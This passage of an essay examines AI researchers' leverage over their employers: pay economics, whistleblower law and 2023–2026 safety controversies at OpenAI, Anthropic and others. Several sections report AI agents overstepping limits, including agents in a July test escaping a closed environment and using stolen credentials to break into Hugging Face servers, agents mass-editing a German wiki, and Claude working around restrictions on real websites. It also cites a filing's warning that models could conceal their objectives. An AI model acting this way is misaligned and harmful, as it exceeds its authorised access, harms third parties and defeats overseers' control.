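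Federal law may eventually fill some of these gaps. In May 2025 a bipartisan group of senators introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who report substantial dangers as well as illegal conduct. In August 2026 Sayidali and her co-authors were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before it. A separate draft that summer might have weakened state protections by overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But by early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

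Protection against dismissal probably matters less to a famous researcher than to the shop workers and factory staff in earlier studies, because she could find another job within days. She has more reason to fear losing her shares, being sued over confidential information, or being considered a risk by other AI companies. A law that only gave her the job back would not protect her from most of these.

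### What $280 million doesn't buy

If a scandal-hit AI developer employed 1,000 researchers at $2 million each and raised their pay by 14%, the first-year increase for people with advanced degrees in the Glassdoor estimates, the raise would cost $280 million a year. That is less than 0.6% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. Such revenue is plausible, since Anthropic took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

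For the ordinary company in the earlier example, with 10,000 staff on $100,000 each, the central estimate of the talent cost was 1.9% of revenue. AI researchers earn twenty times as much, but paying them a premium could take a smaller share of revenue. A scandal would have to raise their pay by 125% to cost as much as a fine of 5% of revenue. They might demand a premium much larger or smaller than 14%, but even one several times as large would be affordable.

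Most of the talent cost for an AI developer is likely to come from lost work. If the departure of a key team delayed a model that would bring in another $10 billion a year by one month, the company would lose about $830 million in revenue, three times the annual premium for all 1,000 researchers. It could lose more if customers switched to a rival that released its model first.

How long the delay lasts depends on what the departing employees knew. Some of their knowledge is in the company's code and records, but some is only in their heads, such as which promising ideas have already failed. Research also depends on trust and long-standing teams, as Axios notes, and frequent departures can unsettle the people who remain. A timely raise can keep a team together, but once the team has left, the same money can only hire people who haven't worked together before.

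However, it is easy to exaggerate how hard a team is to replace. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors, 13 of whom have since left the company. But DeepMind had moved most of the 29 to more urgent projects during the year to July 2026, so it evidently thought it could manage without the team.

Because researchers can change employers easily, they are also easier to replace. A developer that loses an expert in training large models to one rival can try to hire a similar expert from another, though it may have to overpay, and it will struggle if the scandal has put off everybody in the field. But if outsiders regard all the leading companies as equally bad, the experts will keep moving between them for ever higher pay, and no company will have a reason to change its conduct.

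### When AI does the research

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models now do much of its programming and more and more of its research, including safety research. In Mowshowitz's reading of the same filing, Anthropic plans to have AI improve AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

Automation could weaken researchers' bargaining power, but it can also make those who remain more important. Axios reports that some researchers see a narrowing window in which their expertise commands a premium. Suppose that AI takes over most of the work at the developer with 1,000 researchers, so that it needs only 100 people to direct and check the AI's work. Suppose also that one researcher in five would object to serious misconduct and that pay stays at $2 million.

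| | Before automation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers needed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Work lost if 10 of them leave | 1% | 10% |
| Objectors | 200 | 20 |
| Work lost if every objector leaves | 20% | 20% |
| Cost of a 14% premium | $280 million | $28 million |

Each remaining researcher has ten times as much leverage as before, and 20 objectors may find it easier to agree on a demand than 200 would. But the company could now double the pay of all 100 researchers for $200 million, which is less than a 14% raise would have cost before.

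The company also chooses which 100 researchers to keep. It has 800 who don't object, so it could fill every post with one of them if enough of them have the skills. Replacing objectors through resignations and new hires usually takes years, but a large round of job cuts could do it in a day. And if AI can keep a project going for a few months after someone leaves, the company has time to find a replacement, which reduces the lost work that made departures so damaging.

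So far, automation doesn't seem to have reduced the need for people at the leading developers. Anthropic's workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to 杨, although that includes staff who do no research. In the wider technology industry, the gains have gone to experienced people. SignalFire found that twelve large technology companies were hiring about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019, while their most senior engineers could earn as much as directors. SignalFire says AI lets one senior engineer do work that once needed five or six specialists. Higher interest rates and the end of the hiring boom in 2022 probably explain some of the decline in junior hiring, but whatever the cause, junior engineers now have worse alternatives if they leave a job.

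The people with the most leverage in the next few years are likely to be those who set the direction of research and those who can tell whether AI has done it properly. The second group could remain essential for longer, because a company that can't trust its models still needs people who can check them. Anthropic warns in its filing that misaligned models could undermine the research they carry out and conceal their objectives. Even these people could lose their influence if the models become reliable enough to check each other, or if managers believe they have.

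Automation could also make misconduct less likely to come out. If 100 people see what 1,000 used to see, fewer people might object, tell a regulator or talk to a reporter. If the chance of exposure fell from 40% to 20%, the expected penalty would halve, even if every remaining researcher would resign when the news broke.

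## What followed safety controversies at AI developers

AI researchers have publicly tested their bargaining power several times since 2023. The first attempt was the most clearly successful and got a chief executive reinstated.

### The letter that brought Altman back

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. On Monday, employees released a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 signed it. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

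The staff had nearly everything that makes a threat to quit effective. They acted together, and their letter said that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. No company can replace nine-tenths of its workforce in a week. Business Insider later reported that few of them had wanted to work for Microsoft, but the board could not safely assume they were bluffing.

The employees used this power to support management against the board that was supposed to supervise it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the company concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. The employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without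 Altman. So the letter is good evidence that staff can overrule an AI developer's board, but not that they would do so for the sake of safety.

### Silence in exchange for shares

In May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever left without publicly criticizing the company, but Jan Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

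The departures drew attention to OpenAI's exit terms. The news site Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, had refused to sign, though he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause on earned shares. Within a week of Vox's first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not hold them to the promises or cancel their earned shares.

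This was a real concession, and it probably made later criticism easier. But OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, so it gave up only a threat. It also had legal reasons to give way, because agreements that stop people from talking to regulators can break American securities law. Nearly every employee stood to gain, since nearly all of them held shares and would leave one day. Leike's complaint about computing power concerned people outside the company at least as much as those inside it, and it produced no comparable result, though OpenAI did set up a Safety and Security Committee of directors that month, with Altman as a member until September.

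### Two resignations and a Pentagon contract

Two researchers resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not accuse the company of any particular wrong, so managers had nothing definite to concede. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and argued in the *New York Times* that people had confided too much in the chatbot for this to be safe. Meeting her objection would have meant giving up a new source of revenue, and OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements.

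At the end of that month, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon, within hours of the government's break with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google employees and dozens from OpenAI had already signed a letter urging their companies to keep the same limits. Altman admitted within days that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, still resigned a few days later, saying the company had not thought hard enough about surveillance and lethal weapons.

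The employees' letter may have helped produce the new wording, but customers had also reacted. Many people deleted ChatGPT that weekend, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's free app chart. OpenAI changed the terms and kept the contract, which is roughly what a company would do to calm either group while conceding as little as possible.

At Anthropic, staff and management were mostly on the same side. But *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers complicated the company's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. If so, they limited how far its executives could compromise, a kind of influence employees can have without resigning.

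### A break-in, and a petition that managers signed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Anthropic made a similar disclosure about its own models at about the same time. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

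The companies announced the pauses and the incidents together, so workers' reactions to the news cannot have caused the pauses. Managers may have anticipated a reaction, or people who already knew about the incidents may have insisted on a pause, but any competent company would stop a test that had just broken into someone else's servers. OpenAI also brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

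The disclosure does not seem to have set off a wave of resignations, and at least one well-known researcher reportedly returned to OpenAI soon after the news about Hugging Face. Lilian Weng had led safety research there before she left and helped to found Thinking Machines Lab. Her decision is weak evidence of how others reacted, and she may have had the same reasons as the other founders who went back. Still, a lapse that repels an ordinary engineer could attract a safety specialist, who may think the company needs her more than it did before. For such people, the aversion term in the wage model might have the opposite sign.

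A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of several companies released *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. *Pacing the Frontier* eventually had 1,171 signatories, about a third of whom (394) worked at OpenAI.

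The appeal by 1,134 AI staff for the US to find a way to pace AI looks like the largest act of collective voice in the industry's history, but it was hardly dissent. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the appeal, and it did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Sam Altman said on a podcast the same day that the industry might have to pace development. Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement", while Meta declined to comment (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

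Employees could easily sign and stay loyal to their employers because the request was addressed to the US government. An employer gives up nothing when its staff ask the government for new tools, and a rule that slowed every company equally would harm each one less than slowing down alone. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that nobody would stop unilaterally.

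The statement may still have mattered later. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, signed it partly to establish "common knowledge", meaning that people would know how many others shared their worry and that the others knew it too. Employees who are afraid to object alone need that knowledge. A researcher at OpenAI who criticised the company's pace in September knew that hundreds of colleagues, including the chief scientist, had signed something similar.

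### Four days in September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

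*Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his equity was due to vest, which makes it harder to dismiss him as financially motivated. More unusually, colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

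Four days after the resignation, Amodei published a plan for slowing AI development. Its first step was for every leading company to give independent evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. The evaluators would see what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

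The timing is suggestive, but Amodei could have been preparing the plan for weeks. He had signed the July statement, which makes much the same argument, and he gave two reasons of his own: models were increasingly able to build their successors, and safety incidents were piling up, including at Anthropic. There were plenty of other pressures in those weeks:

- Researchers had found that OpenAI kept quiet about an earlier episode, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits.
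- Three senators who had disagreed about AI moved behind the same bill after Coxon's posts, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), and Bernie Sanders promised legislation to pause AI development.
- Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.
- OpenAI was short of computing power. It had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes, so a slower pace might have cost it less than usual.

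Siddiqui also describes a staff meeting that month, before Amodei's plan appeared, at which Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman publicly accepted that a shift towards safety would involve sacrifices, and said they were worth making to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. He could have meant the confidence of voters, investors, customers or staff.

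Coxon's resignation mattered because an insider with little to gain told outsiders that the danger was real, and politicians listened. Its effect did not come from the loss of his work, since Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and could manage without one of them. His colleagues' replies may have added some pressure over staffing, because they gave Amodei a reason to wonder who would leave next. But a resignation of this kind is closer to whistleblowing than to a withdrawal of labour, and its influence probably depends on rarity, so the tenth such letter will not reach 100 million people.

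### What staff say they won

Employees have also claimed credit for changes in OpenAI's politics. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Curi reports that employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

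An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. This is almost exactly the discipline view, and it comes from someone with money at stake. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. If both of them think staff have this much power, executives may well think so too.

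OpenAI's spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company welcomes internal debate but bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology. Other sources told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash, and that companies had begun to shape rules they now thought inevitable. Employees and the company each have a reason to favor their own account, since employees like to think they changed something and a company would rather appear to follow the evidence than its staff.

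Brockman's donation is the case where researchers are most likely to have had real influence, because they had objected to that particular group and his concession addressed their objection. However, the concession cost him nothing, and neither it nor OpenAI's support for the two state bills changed how the company builds or tests its models.

### Three dismissals, two accounts

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

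OpenAI's first statement said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures and broken the trust its work depends on. On 9 October it added that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, which it did not connect with METR or Hugging Face. It has not described the violations.

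The researchers had responded the day before that second statement, in an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had followed the company's norms at the time. The table lists the conduct they discuss.

| Researcher | Conduct at issue, by the researchers' account | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for an investigation without precedent |
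| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the accident within minutes |
| Balesni | Sharing material with outsiders while working on commitments between companies | He removed sensitive details first, kept his managers informed and believed that senior people supported the work |

They also denied leaking a story about a new design that would make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They wrote that the story had undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. Colleagues were also repeating a rumour about a memo to the board, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

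The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Wang agrees that she opened an email she should not have seen, and Balesni agrees that he gave outsiders edited material. They dispute whether any of this broke the rules and whether the rules were clear. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing the dates and the policies. It may have good reasons not to, such as former employees' privacy, the risk of a lawsuit and the sensitivity of the information. The researchers have their own interests, since an accusation of mishandling secrets could follow them to every later employer in a small field. They also cannot know what OpenAI's investigators found out about a fellow researcher's conduct, or what the executives were thinking.

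Both accounts could be partly true. A company can find a genuine breach and still punish it more severely because the person is a nuisance. Testing this would require information that nobody outside OpenAI has about how it handled similar lapses by people who worked on products.

Wang said the message to OpenAI's remaining staff was that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. But the company has not said which conversations with METR were violations, so even employees who believe its account don't know which ones are safe, and the cautious response is to have fewer of them. Even justified dismissals could therefore discourage staff from raising concerns. The researchers asked for written rules on working with outside organisations, which would take OpenAI little effort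 and would help whether or not its account is true.

### The man who wrote the safety reports

Two days after the news of the dismissals, David Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he had quit OpenAI. He had helped draft its preparedness framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. In his account, summarised in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear. He wrote that this approach guarantees periodic failures and that the failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable. He thinks AI now needs precautions more like those in aviation or nuclear power.

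OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, pausing training or holding models back when needed. It announced no change in response to his essay. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch, which covered the resignation, did not report a link with the dismissals, despite the timing. An essay for a national magazine also usually takes more than two days to prepare.

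Robinson described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years. Most of the staff must therefore have joined after the spring of 2023, and many of them after the boardroom crisis, the departures of 2024 or both. They took the job knowing that a series of safety researchers had left in protest. This may be large-scale sorting. But OpenAI grew so quickly that most of its staff would have been new even without the scandals, and some of the newcomers surely joined because they wanted to make it safer. A third of the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* came from OpenAI, so some of its employees were evidently still worried.

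Robinson's departure illustrates Hirschman's problem better than Coxon's does. Robinson's job was to decide what a safety report should say before each launch, and OpenAI chooses his successor. Coxon worked on making models more capable, which Anthropic can find somebody else to do.

### Anthropic in October

The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon was due to appear before the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of the big AI companies, as lawmakers considered a package of AI bills. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had requested his appearance. CBS News carried a video of the testimony, in which he stood by his warning.

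On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. As in July, it announced the problem and the remedy together, so any pressure from staff must have come before the public knew. No resignation or staff letter over this report has become public.

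Six days later Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It had kept most of a demanding promise within five weeks. Anthropic cannot veto the staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions, so they have slightly less than the complete editorial freedom Amodei had described.

By then, regulators were also pressing Anthropic. On 26 October the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives as part of a widening inquiry into AI safety (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors the same day. A company facing an inquiry and selling shares has an obvious reason to welcome outside inspectors, whether or not its researchers care. But Amodei made the promise before the demand arrived, in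 the same week that his alignment lead publicly agreed with a critic.

### Do OpenAI's assessors owe anything to its staff?

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes them as credible partners but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. Apollo's published terms illustrate the gap.

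| | Promised in September | Apollo's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing at OpenAI, permanent at Anthropic | Four months, with a team of six |
| Access | Like an employee's | Selected models, training data and records, and some of the researchers |
| Publication | At Anthropic, no editorial control by the company | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
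| What employees say | Not specified | Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |

The last row matters most for staff. If an employee tells Apollo about an undocumented problem, OpenAI can decline to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the employee said. The arrangement lets worried employees talk to inspectors but gives OpenAI some control over what the inspectors can pass on.

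Staff pressure could have contributed in two ways. It might have helped to produce the September pledge, if Coxon's resignation influenced Amodei and Amodei's promise then influenced Altman. In that case OpenAI was mainly keeping up with a rival, and the pressure came from Anthropic's staff rather than its own. Or the three dismissed researchers might have made it harder for OpenAI to abandon the pledge. The first recommendation in their letter was that OpenAI keep its commitment to embed outside auditors, and they feared the company would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR.

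OpenAI kept working with METR. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. The continued work fits both accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI may have kept METR because the letter had made dropping it embarrassing, or it may never have meant to drop METR, as one would expect if the dismissals had nothing to do with METR.

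OpenAI says the agreements fulfill commitments under an accord it signed with the White House in late September, and does not credit its staff or Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz finds this explanation plausible, and also takes the silence about the pledge as a sign that the company is retreating from it. The accord is the simplest explanation for an agreement of some kind in November, but it cannot explain Altman's pledge, which he made about two weeks before the accord.

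OpenAI offered a narrower version of what its researchers were asking for and credited the government. If fear of losing those researchers had been the main motive, it would have had good reason to offer something closer to their request and to tell them so. Staff pressure probably helped put outside evaluators on the agenda in September but had little influence on what they would be allowed to do.

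### Google, Meta and xAI

Even disputed cases of staff changing safety practice are hard to find at other developers. Google's employees have mostly fought the company over military work. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety report that usually accompanies a major model. It published one about three weeks later, after outside experts complained. Senior Google staff, including the company's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but Google did not join OpenAI and Anthropic in endorsing it when it appeared.

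In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and a senator opened an inquiry. Some researchers left Meta's new AI laboratory that month, a few only weeks after joining, but none publicly blamed the guidelines.

In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, were making sexualised images of real women, and sometimes of children, on the social network X. xAI restricted the feature in mid-January. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. Two more co-founders left in February, which meant that half of the original twelve had gone. Former employees told The Verge that they had become disillusioned with the company's disregard for safety.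 But xAI had just merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and Musk said that a reorganisation had required the company to part with some people.

In each of these cases, journalists, outside experts or regulators were pressing the company when it acted, and no organised demand from staff had become public. Employees may have complained internally. People who care strongly about safety may also choose to work at OpenAI or Anthropic, which would give those two companies more vocal staff and leave the others with fewer people to object.

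### No published numbers

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how applications, accepted offers or departures changed after any of these episodes. For AI developers, there is nothing comparable to the Glassdoor click data, or even to the disputed acceptance rates at Facebook. The Zeki and SignalFire figures mostly cover periods of a year or more, which is too long to isolate the effect of one scandal.

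Better departure figures might still not reveal a scandal's effect. Suppose OpenAI has 2,000 researchers and engineers and loses 21% of them a year, the rate that Zeki's figures imply. About 35 would leave in an average month, but in most months the number would vary by chance between 23 and 47. DesJardine and Briscoe found that a severe penalty raises turnover by about 4% of its normal level, which here would mean one or two extra departures a month. A scandal would have to drive out a dozen people in one month to be noticeable in the total.

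The public resignations are a tiny part of these departures. Hitzig, Kalinowski and Robinson left OpenAI in 2026 and explained why, but by the same arithmetic about 420 researchers and engineers would leave in a year. Some of the others surely had the same objections but kept quiet, though most of them probably left for the usual reasons.

Offer acceptance rates would be a better measure, because candidates can react more easily than employees. The most useful comparison would be of acceptance rates for the same jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic in the weeks before and after 22 July, although Anthropic's own disclosure followed so closely that job seekers may have thought no better of one company than of the other. Coxon's resignation in September would be a better date to use, because Coxon named both companies but had just left only one of them. Recruiters at both companies have the acceptance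 rates, but neither company has released them.
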